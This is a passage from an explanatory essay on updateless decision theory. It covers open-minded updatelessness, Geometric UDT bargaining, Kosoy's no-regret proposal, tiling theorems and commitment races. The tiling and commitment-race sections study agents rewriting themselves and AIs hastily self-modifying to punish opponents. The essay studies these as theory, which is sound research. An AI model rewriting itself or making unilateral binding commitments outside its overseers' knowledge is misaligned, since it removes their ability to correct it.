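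He first compares it to the assumption, common in theories of learning, that the world contains no *traps*, meaning mistakes the agent can never undo. Nobody believes this of the real world, but if any untried act might be fatal, it may never be rational to experiment. Theorists therefore make the assumption so that they can study learning at all. The comparison gives us a reason to study agents with bounded entanglements, but no reason to expect real agents' entanglements to be bounded.

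The other defence is that a limited agent can only concretely believe in finitely many correlations at a time, so the bound might hold automatically. This may not be enough, because a single belief such as "Omega will come every week forever" covers infinitely many decisions.

Demski leaves open whether any prior can both support learning about a wide range of decision problems and keep entanglements bounded. He thinks Diffractor has made some progress on this.

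### Thinking of something new

An agent may also need a different prior because it failed to think of something. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study agents that are *unaware* of some possibilities. Such an agent has never considered these possibilities, which is different from considering them unlikely. For example, someone might discover a rule of a board game halfway through playing it. Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems could be unaware in this way. In some negotiations, whoever commits first has an advantage, so an AI might rush into a commitment before it has thought of everything that matters.

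A *closed-mindedly* updateless agent keeps its plan when it becomes aware of something new. It can't always do this, since a newly discovered rule may forbid the move it planned. An *open-mindedly* updateless agent asks which prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

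Macé and colleagues use the game of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first, and she sees its move before she moves. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and they crash. A normal predictor dares if it foresees that she would swerve in response, and otherwise swerves. Against this predictor, her best policy is to dare regardless of its move.

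There may also be a crazy predictor, which dares no matter what Alice's policy is. If the prior probability of a crazy predictor is $c$, always daring is worth $-10c$. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth $-1$, because both types of predictor will then dare. So Alice should commit to always daring only if $c$ is below 0.1.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare, expecting the predictor to swerve, but it dares, and she realizes it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. One rule, which Macé and colleagues call unrealistic, divides probability equally among the types. This makes $c$ one half, so always daring would have been worth −5, and she swerves.

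Alice might instead think about the evolutionary processes that could produce crazy predictors, and conclude that $c$ should have been 1%. Always daring would then have been worth −0.1, so she dares, even though she can see that she will crash. The predictor's move led her to think of the crazy type, but she doesn't use that move as evidence when setting $c$. An open-minded agent changes its prior when it has a new idea but remains updateless about ordinary observations.

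A normal predictor can exploit this. When $c$ is one half, it foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and give way, so it dares and she gets −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by keeping her old policy whenever a change would let an opponent exploit her. But then she would crash into every crazy predictor, and under her new prior that policy is worth −5 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They prefer the agent that is sometimes exploited.

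Macé and colleagues don't settle how to choose the revised prior. A popular rule keeps the ratios between the old possibilities the same. If Alice gave 75% to normal predictors and 25% to forgetful ones, and now gives 20% to crazy ones, the other two fall to 60% and 20%. Some philosophers object that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded" from a similar proposal in statistics by Wenmackers and Romeijn. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines whether such learners arrive at the truth.

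Becoming aware of new possibilities doesn't help the agent that keeps paying Omega over one coin, because it understood the whole game from the first week. It doesn't help with Lizard World either, since a broad prior already includes the lizards. A co-author of the original work later explained that they had also meant to let an agent revise its prior by reflecting philosophically on how it ought to set priors. That could help if the agent came to think it had given the lizards too much weight. The 2023 post leaves such reflection for later work.

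### Could better beliefs be just another observation?

Demski's imaginary critic doubts that an agent needs a separate process for changing its prior. Suppose Alice trusts Bob's judgement more than her own, so that if she learned his probability for some event $X$, she would adopt it:

$$P_A\big(X \mid P_B(X) = y\big) = y.$$

This is called the *reflection principle*. Bob could be Alice's own future self, who has had more time to think. An updateless agent can then treat its future self's better beliefs as an observation, and choose in advance a policy that covers every form they might take.

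Demski replies that Alice would have to consider every set of beliefs Bob might have, and Bob's beliefs may be at least as complicated as hers. Even if Bob only assigned probabilities to 20 yes-or-no questions, rounded to the nearest percentage point, there would be about $10^{40}$ possibilities. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, made the related point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, and the agent itself can't be one of them.

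The critic concludes that agents change their priors only because doing so takes less effort than planning for every possible improvement. Demski accepts this as one way to think about it, but he worries that it still treats pure updatelessness as the ideal that limited agents try to approximate.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the name more broadly, for any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. This broader use includes Demski's own proposal, which grew out of an idea that Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to him. An agent could divide its prior into hypotheses and choose its policy as if the hypotheses were bargaining with one another.

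The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution for bargaining. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. The solution is the agreement with the highest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the solution benefits both sides whenever such an agreement is possible.

Demski applies this to a short version of the repeated mugging. Omega visits five times over a single toss, and the agent has $500. If the agent pays $k$ times, it ends with $500 − $100$k$ after tails and $500 + $10,000$k$ after heads. Demski sets both fallbacks at $0, so the agent maximises

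$$(500 - 100k)(500 + 10{,}000k).$$

| Payments | Wealth after tails | Wealth after heads | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | $25,250 | 0 |

An ordinary updateless agent decides by the average and pays five times. The bargaining agent pays twice. Its decision depends on how much money it has, because the product falls quickly as its wealth after tails approaches zero. If Omega kept coming back, an agent that started with $W$ would stop after paying a little under half of it (49.5%, if it could pay any amount). An agent that started with $5,000 would pay on all five visits.

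We can also describe the bargaining agent as maximising expected utility, but only with a different prior. If tails has a probability of 100/101, the agent is indifferent to how often it pays, so paying exactly twice is optimal. Under any other prior, it would do best to pay either always or never. So a coin that was fair in the original prior may not be fair after the bargaining.

Demski calls the argument hand-wavy, and it depends heavily on the fallback of $0. If the agents in both worlds would otherwise have kept their $500, the agent in the tails world could only lose by paying, so the agents would not agree. Demski suggests imagining the mugging as part of a larger bargain. For example, in the symmetric game, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, an agent that pays gains $9,900 in each world.

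### Geometric UDT

A year later, *Geometric UDT* turned this idea into a concrete proposal. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) It has three steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \ldots, H_n$.
2. Take as the fallback $\pi_0$ the policy that an updateful agent would follow.
3. Choose the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(E[U \mid \pi, H_i] - E[U \mid \pi_0, H_i]\Big).$$

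The updateful fallback could be ordinary evidential decision theory with updating, or the agent could pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its updated probabilities, and act on it. In both cases, a hypothesis influences the fallback more as the evidence for it grows. The final policy should do at least as well as the fallback according to every hypothesis, so if people love puppies, they do no worse than if they had built an updateful AI.

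Take the AI that must find out whether people love rainbows or puppies, and suppose both hypotheses are nosy neighbours. Under each hypothesis, what the AI makes in the other world then matters as much as what it makes in the world where that hypothesis is true. With Demski's original numbers, no trade can benefit both hypotheses, because every extra rainbow in either world takes the place of puppies. The AI therefore keeps to the fallback and gives people in each world what they love, instead of making rainbows everywhere.

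Trade becomes possible if the two worlds suit different things. Suppose that filling the rainbow world with rainbows is worth 100 to people who love rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who love puppies. The puppy world is very rainy, so filling it with rainbows is worth 200 and filling it with puppies only 45. (These numbers extend Demski's example.)

| Policy | Value if people love rainbows | Value if people love puppies | Average | Gains over the fallback | Product |
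|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what people in that world love (fallback) | 100 | 45 | 72.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| rainbows in both worlds | 300 | 0 | 150 | 200 and −45 | −9,000 |
| puppies in both worlds | 0 | 135 | 67.5 | −100 and 90 | −9,000 |
| puppies in the rainbow world, rainbows in the puppy world | 200 | 90 | 145 | 100 and 45 | 4,500 |

An ordinary updateless AI makes rainbows in both worlds, because that has the highest average. Under Geometric UDT, it chooses the bottom row, which is worth twice as much as the fallback under either hypothesis. People who love puppies then live in a universe full of rainbows. This still serves them, because they care just as much about the other world, where the AI would have made twice as many puppies as it could make in theirs.

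The chosen policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better under one hypothesis without being worse under another. It therefore maximises expected utility under some prior. In this example, that prior gives rainbows a probability between about 18% and 47%, instead of the original 50%. Demski calls the original prior "honest" and the one that results from bargaining "fair". An AI with the honest prior may completely ignore the true hypothesis about human values despite overwhelming evidence for it.

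One commenter pointed out a flaw in the formula. The product of two losses is positive, so an AI that made nothing in either world would also score 4,500 (−100 × −45). To fix this, the designer has to exclude policies that are worse than the fallback under even one hypothesis.

Directly opposed hypotheses cause a larger problem. Suppose we add one hypothesis that people want as many statues as possible and another that they want as few as possible. The trade between rainbows and puppies involves no statues, so both new hypotheses gain zero, and the product is 100 × 45 × 0 × 0 = 0. The AI is now indifferent between this trade and the fallback. If it builds statues, one of the new hypotheses loses as much as the other gains.

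Two opposed hypotheses can thus block every improvement, however unlikely they are. Demski thinks the rule could probably be modified to deal with this. If the set of hypotheses is so broad that each has its exact opposite, every change is worse according to some hypothesis, so no improvements are possible. He expects such broad sets to be common with machine learning. He suggests that the policy might then have to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition", a group of hypotheses that almost certainly includes true human values.

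The result also depends on how the designer divides the prior. Demski offers a version that gives more weight to more probable hypotheses, for example by raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. Splitting one hypothesis into two identical halves then makes no difference, but other divisions still matter. If counterfactual mugging with a fair coin is a single hypothesis, paying is worth $4,950 more than the updateful fallback of refusing, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so the agent refuses. The agent averages over uncertainty within a hypothesis but bargains between hypotheses, so the designer still has to decide which uncertainties to treat in which way.

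### Learning about logic but not about physics

Kosoy is less hopeful about a general compromise. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, she argues that an agent can't be perfectly faithful to its prior and also learn. To learn, it must eventually act on something like its updated beliefs, which it can't do if a counterfactual world influences it forever.

She compares this to the problem of traps. Suppose an untried door leads to $100 a day for ten years, but the agent's prior gives a 1% chance that it leads to a loss of $100 million. The expected gain from opening it is about $361,000 and the expected loss is $1,000,000, so the agent leaves it shut and never finds out that it was safe. An agent that is careful about traps has to rely on its prior, and will miss some opportunities as a result.

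Kosoy would therefore have the agent keep acting on its prior about physics but learn about logic. Computations are much safer to experiment with, because an agent can run a program, see its output and try another without lasting harm, as long as we can ignore the side effects of running programs.

The proposal builds on a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes the theory, in which each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. A mathematical operation then determines which computations the universe carries out. Kosoy now calls the theory formal computational realism.

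The agent has to meet a *no-regret* condition. *Regret* is the difference between how badly the agent does and how badly it would have done with the best available policy. Let $L(\tau)$ be the expected loss from the policy the agent has arrived at after computing for time $\tau$, and let $L^*(\tau)$ be the lowest expected loss of any policy at that point. Both use the agent's fixed prior about the physical world, together with the correct results of computations. Leaving out some refinements, the condition says that

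$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau<N}\big(L(\tau) - L^*(\tau)\big)$$

must approach zero, or fall below it, as $N$ grows.

The condition allows the agent to make mistakes about mathematics, but not forever. Suppose Omega asks for $100 at every step based on the same digit of pi, and the agent needs 1,000 steps to compute the digit and stop paying. Its average regret is $10 after 10,000 steps and 10 cents after a million, so it meets the condition. An agent that pays forever has an average regret of $100 however long the game lasts.

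Kosoy expects an agent of this kind to refuse if Omega keeps reusing one digit, but to pay if Omega moves on to a new digit each time, or after every so many rounds. She hasn't yet worked out the exact conditions. The difference makes sense over many rounds. Of 100 different digits, about 50 will be odd, so an agent that pays ends up about $495,000 ahead. If Omega uses a single even digit 100 times, the same policy loses $10,000. Demski similarly counts a coin toss as fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence that comes up heads about half the time and contains no other pattern he could exploit.

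With a physical coin, Kosoy's agent would presumably keep paying Omega every week, which Dai was happy with. The lizards also keep their influence, because whether the agent is on Earth is a fact about the physical world. Kosoy believes that her condition implies something like Eventual Learning, but she has not proved it yet.

Information may also be hard to classify as logical or physical. If the agent learns Omega's digit from a calculator, it has found out something about pi, but it has also observed which numeral lit up on a screen. The agent stops paying if this counts as the result of a computation, but if it counts as an observation, the agent still gives weight to worlds where the screen shows an odd digit and keeps paying $100 a week.

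## Is there a right amount of updatelessness?

However an agent classifies the calculator's output, it updates on some facts and not on others, as it does under every compromise between learning and following a fixed prior. Supporters of pure updatelessness object that an agent which updates on anything important will want to rewrite itself so that it doesn't. In week 19 of the repeated mugging, for example, the agent with the halving schedule would give up almost $490,050 for a device that forced it to keep paying. If an agent free to change itself would become updateless anyway, its designer might as well make it updateless from the start.

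This argument works only if updateless agents don't want to rewrite themselves too. An agent *tiles* if it would build or become successors that decide the same way it does. In the dialogue at the end of the Lizard World essay, Demski's imaginary critic assumes that updateless agents tile. Demski answered in August 2024 that this was only a conjecture, since he knew of no theorem proving it. He suspected that an agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself out of ignorance.

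### Theorems about updateless agents

Seven months later, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport proved several such theorems in *Understanding Trust*. As far as they knew, these were the first published tiling theorems for updateless decision theory. Earlier work dealt with agents that have to prove their successors will act well, and Löb's theorem obstructs those proofs. Armstrong had noticed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

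The simplest result concerns Dai's corrected rule, which compares whole policies. Some acts in a policy may be *self-modifying*, meaning that they force a particular response to some other observation. Every policy $\pi$ has an *effective policy*, $\text{eff}(\pi)$, with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification. Suppose that under one policy, the agent solders in a circuit on Thursday, and the circuit forces it to pay Omega on Friday. Under the effective policy, the agent only pretends to solder on Thursday, then pays on Friday without being forced to.

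The theorem assumes *policy fairness*: if two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by the agent's prior. The world may punish an agent for refusing to pay, but not for being written in one programming language instead of another. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy $\pi_m$ that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy includes none, so $\text{eff}(\text{eff}(\pi_m)) = \text{eff}(\pi_m)$.
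3. By policy fairness, $\pi_m$ and $\text{eff}(\pi_m)$ therefore have the same expected utility.
4. So the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy to all the others.

Policy fairness is the only condition in the proof that requires the prior to be sensible, and a broad prior may well violate it. For example, if a world with a prior weight of one in a million gives 10 million units of utility to any agent that solders its own circuits, soldering adds 10 units of expected utility. So Demski's suspicion about broad priors could still be right.

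Demski and his co-authors are also dissatisfied with this theorem because the agent settles everything in one computation, so its earlier self never has to trust a later one. A realistic agent has to think afresh when it meets a situation, and its earlier self can't predict what it will conclude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on decision theory prompted Dai's, and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed that tiling results should allow for this, a requirement they called the *Vingean principle*.

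Dai's first version fits the principle better, because it chooses one act for one observation while remaining unsure what it does elsewhere. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then presses one again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other choice is red, regardless of what it presses now, then red has an expected value of $4 and green $2. An agent that believes this in both rounds presses red twice and gets $5 instead of $10, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.

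The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called *policy coordination*. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own act. Together with policy fairness, this implies that Dai's first version never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. The authors admit that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the agent trusts its decisions only because they assumed it thinks those decisions are good.

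The third theorem reaches the same conclusion in a way that respects the Vingean principle. It has five assumptions:

- Each self-modifying act fixes exactly one other response, which can't itself be self-modifying.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway (*fine-grained fairness*).
- If the agent supposes that it will give whichever response belongs to the best pair of responses, it expects at least the value of that pair.
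- The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it follows its own decision rule, though it needn't know which acts the rule will select.

An appendix proves a variant in which the agent never changes its mind about which other response is best when it learns one of its responses. The third assumption in the list is demanding because the agent has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it.

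The first assumption is also severe. The authors hope to relax it but expect some limit on self-modification to remain, because an agent that changes itself permanently can't observe all the consequences in finite time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which isn't about updateless agents, uses computability theory to study programs that must verify changes to themselves. It identifies a failure that a better proxy for the program's objective can't remove, although restrictions such as a finite list of proposed changes can.

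None of the theorems covers an agent with limited computing time. Such an agent learns by thinking, so it is unclear what counts as an observation. One idea, from unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat, is to treat the *Logical Induction* market's whole next list of prices as the observation. The market then moves from one stage to the next by ordinary conditioning:

$$P_{n+1}(\varphi) = P_n(\varphi \mid \text{the next price list is } Q).$$

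The constraints also permit a market that assigns probability zero to any change in its own prices, including changes that actually happen. Demski and his co-authors think they need further constraints to prove a tiling theorem for this case.

### A successor with different correlations

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example in which an agent doesn't want an updateless successor. Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can deploy a program that never pays, or an updateless agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and has her prior and goals. Bob has the same two options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to choose either.

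Alice is sure that two updateless successors would act alike. But she believes her own choice is no evidence about which successor Bob will choose or what it will do. Nobody in the example can predict or observe anyone else.

An updateless successor would pay, because paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 to it and not paying is worth nothing. From Alice's position, though, there is a 50% chance that Bob's successor will send the $10 no matter which successor she deploys. She expects $5 from deploying the program that never pays and $4 from deploying the updateless agent, so she deploys the program.

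A commenter on Demski's essay argued that an updateless parent would have the same problem. A decision made on Monday is a different event from one made on Friday, so the same prior may correlate them with different things. The agent on Monday has no reason to let its later self make sacrifices for the sake of correlations that Monday's decision lacks.

Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, so the useful questions are when an agent tiles and how unfortunate it is to need those assumptions. The disputed assumption is that an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. Fine-grained fairness requires this, and the example violates it. Alice still expects $5 if she makes sure that her successor doesn't pay, but she expects nothing if she supposes that an updateless successor decides not to pay, because Bob's updateless successor would decide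 the same. Demski considers deciding early rather than late to be a difference in how the agent computes its policy, and tiling results have to assume that this difference doesn't affect the outcome.

The commenter agreed that the assumption would defeat the counterexample, but wouldn't rely on it in practice. A person deciding how to program an AI is probably correlated mostly with other people and other evolved species, while a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later is probably correlated mostly with other superintelligences. This seems right, and it weakens the argument that every self-modifying agent ends up updateless. Demski thinks updateless decision theory may well need generalising. He would count it as a success if, without the assumption, an updateless agent at least chose its successor sensibly.

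### Partly updateless agents

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't solve most of the problems people hope it will. An agent could commit to a policy immediately and never revise it, or it could update on everything. Many theories fall between these extremes and have the agent update on only some kinds of information.

Soto notes that these theories can't all be ranked from least to most updateless. An agent that updates on coin tosses but not on digits of pi is neither more nor less updateless than one that does the reverse. With ten kinds of information, there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones to update on. A "right amount" of updatelessness would therefore have to specify which information the agent updates on, as well as how much.

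Any piece of information might help or harm an agent. For example, the digit of pi that served as Omega's coin also showed which envelope to open. The agent could plan for both uses because it foresaw them, but usually an agent doesn't know which situations it will meet, or even which facts it will have a chance to learn.

Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding what to use is no substitute for being updateless. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has already lost the advantage of being updateless, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless anyway.

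Finnveden finds a rule for which evidence to update on, but only for worlds where nobody predicts anyone. Suppose Alice wants to help Carol only if Carol's choice has some influence on hers, meaning that Alice is more likely to help if Carol does. If Alice first updates on her own choice, that influence is zero, because her choice is now fixed whatever Carol does, and they miss a deal that would have benefited both of them. Alice can still update on other evidence, as long as it isn't an effect of her choice. If she puts Carol's influence at 0.5, and a test is equally likely to show that it is 0 or 1, her estimate is still 0.5 on average, and the test only helps her direct her help better. The rule doesn't cover predictors such as Omega, who create most of the problems that updatelessness was meant to solve.

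### A race to commit

Soto is most worried about agents that bargain with one another. His example is Chicken. We can use the same payoffs as before, but now neither player is a perfect predictor. Each can commit to daring now, or wait and think about the other player. A player that waits will swerve if it finds the other has committed. Suppose that if both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each.

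| | The other commits | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | −10 | 0 |
| Wait | −1 | −0.5 |

Let $h$ be the probability that the other player commits. Committing is worth $-10h$ and waiting is worth $-0.5 - 0.5h$, so committing is better if $h$ is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. Suppose both players start with a rough guess of 2%. Each values committing at −0.2 and waiting at −0.51, so both commit and crash.

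A little more thought might have shown either player that the other was reasoning in the same way. But each player's early beliefs imply that if it keeps thinking, it may discover a commitment it would have to give in to, and that an opponent that expects this has more reason to commit. Both watching the opponent and working out its incentives carry this risk, since working out its incentives is a crude way of simulating it. The player therefore has a *trapped prior*, an early belief that recommends acting before the player can correct it. This is like Wyeth's worry about following an early mistake forever, except that here the mistake also gives other agents a reason to hurry.

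*The Commitment Races problem* illustrates the same danger with two drivers who throw their steering wheels out of the window at the same moment. In another of its examples, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they differ slightly on what counts as bullying.

### Can a good policy avoid the race?

Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness does not involve refusing to learn. In his view, an updateless agent learns by responding to information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. He argued that information can hurt it only if another agent deliberately punishes it for knowing something, and that the punisher should lose by doing so.

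Soto agreed with this description and said he had called updateless agents "scared" of information only to illustrate the point. But in the game of Chicken, each player considered a policy of swerving if the other commits, and rejected it because its expected value under the prior was only −0.51. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent can respond to information, but a player with a bad prior may still choose not to.

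Another commenter suggested a policy that makes bullying unprofitable. The agent dares with some probability $q$ even after learning that the other player has committed. Committing is then worth $-10q$ to the bully, while waiting is worth −0.5, so any $q$ above 5% deters it. At 5%, the agent loses 1.45 instead of 1 in each encounter with a bully. But this deters only opponents that foresee it. Soto also asked why the agent would want to dare once it knows the other has committed, unless it cares about fairness or counterfactual worlds for their own sake. An opponent with a different notion of fairness might punish it for daring.

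Agents that can read each other's code might avoid the problem with what the commenter called a *logical handshake*, in which each does its part of a joint plan if it is confident that the other will too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of the program meet and the maximum is large enough, both find the proof and cooperate, by a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Soto thinks logical handshakes are among the more likely ways for agents to coordinate. But copies don't disagree about fairness, and agents that aren't copies have to think about each other before they can shake hands. A trapped prior discourages that thinking.

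Another suggestion was to update on all computations but not on observations, much as Kosoy recommends. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, though the proposal's supporter accepted that the agent would lose money in some logical muggings. Soto doubted that other agents would do the same. If an agent always responds to what it works out about its opponents, an opponent can commit first and count on the agent to give way.

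Even very intelligent agents may not find a solution that we can't, because, as Soto points out, some tasks get harder as the agent improves. A Go player that improves can beat humans more easily, but finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more intelligent agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences settle on the same level of updatelessness.

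It is also unclear which agents would survive longest. Soto compares a completely updateless agent to a gambler who maximises expected wealth. Someone who stakes everything on each of ten even-money bets, with a 60% chance of winning each, has higher expected wealth than a cautious gambler but a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. A more updateful agent avoids such disasters, though others may exploit it until it has little left.

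### Can a general theory settle the amount?

Soto concludes that no general theory can determine how updateless an agent should be. For any rule about which updates are safe, an agent could be punished in some environment for following it. Demski wants agents to update on which beliefs they endorse, but they could be punished for that too. Soto therefore recommends studying the priors that people and AIs actually have and the environments they are likely to face, using rougher methods and much trial and error.

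Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes agents for updating on the beliefs they endorse, provided that the resulting theory still behaves fairly sanely when somebody does. He doesn't claim that any rule is safe everywhere. Theorists can then make their assumptions more realistic, and he expects the main picture to hold, much as Newton's theory of gravity still agrees with general relativity in most practical cases. Eventual Learning and Geometric UDT are attempts at general rules in this spirit. Diffractor has similar unpublished results, in which updateless policies do well in the long run if the world contains few facts that are harmful to learn.

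Soto objected that Demski says he wants to know which AIs people should build, but is looking for designs that would be right for anyone, anywhere. Demski thinks general work can still help people choose which AIs to build. They agree that no rule works for every prior and every environment, but disagree about whether assumptions simple enough for proving theorems will tell us much about real agents.

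A version of counterfactual mugging from *Understanding Trust* gives each side some support. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega tosses the coin 200 times in front of the agent, and it lands tails every time. The probability of another tails is now 201/202. (The number of tosses and the stakes used here are illustrative.)

In one variant, Omega pays the $10,000 after heads only if the agent would have paid after seeing *these* 200 tosses. With the usual stakes, paying is worth

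$$\tfrac{1}{202} \times \$10{,}000 - \tfrac{201}{202} \times \$100 = -\$50,$$

so the updateless agent refuses, just as if it had updated on the 200 tosses. In the other variant, Omega ignores the tosses the agent saw. After heads, it pays the $10,000 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over everything the tosses might have shown. Being willing to pay after 200 tails now raises the payout after any other sequence too. Since the unknown coin has an even chance of landing heads overall, paying is worth about $4,900, and the agent pays.

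Demski and his co-authors conclude that an updateless agent should act as if it had updated on the tosses exactly when Omega's own reasoning takes them into account. A single general rule gets both variants right, as Demski would hope, but only if the prior describes how Omega reasons, which is the sort of particular fact Soto wants to study. An agent unsure which variant it faces will pay if it gives the second variant a probability above about 1%.
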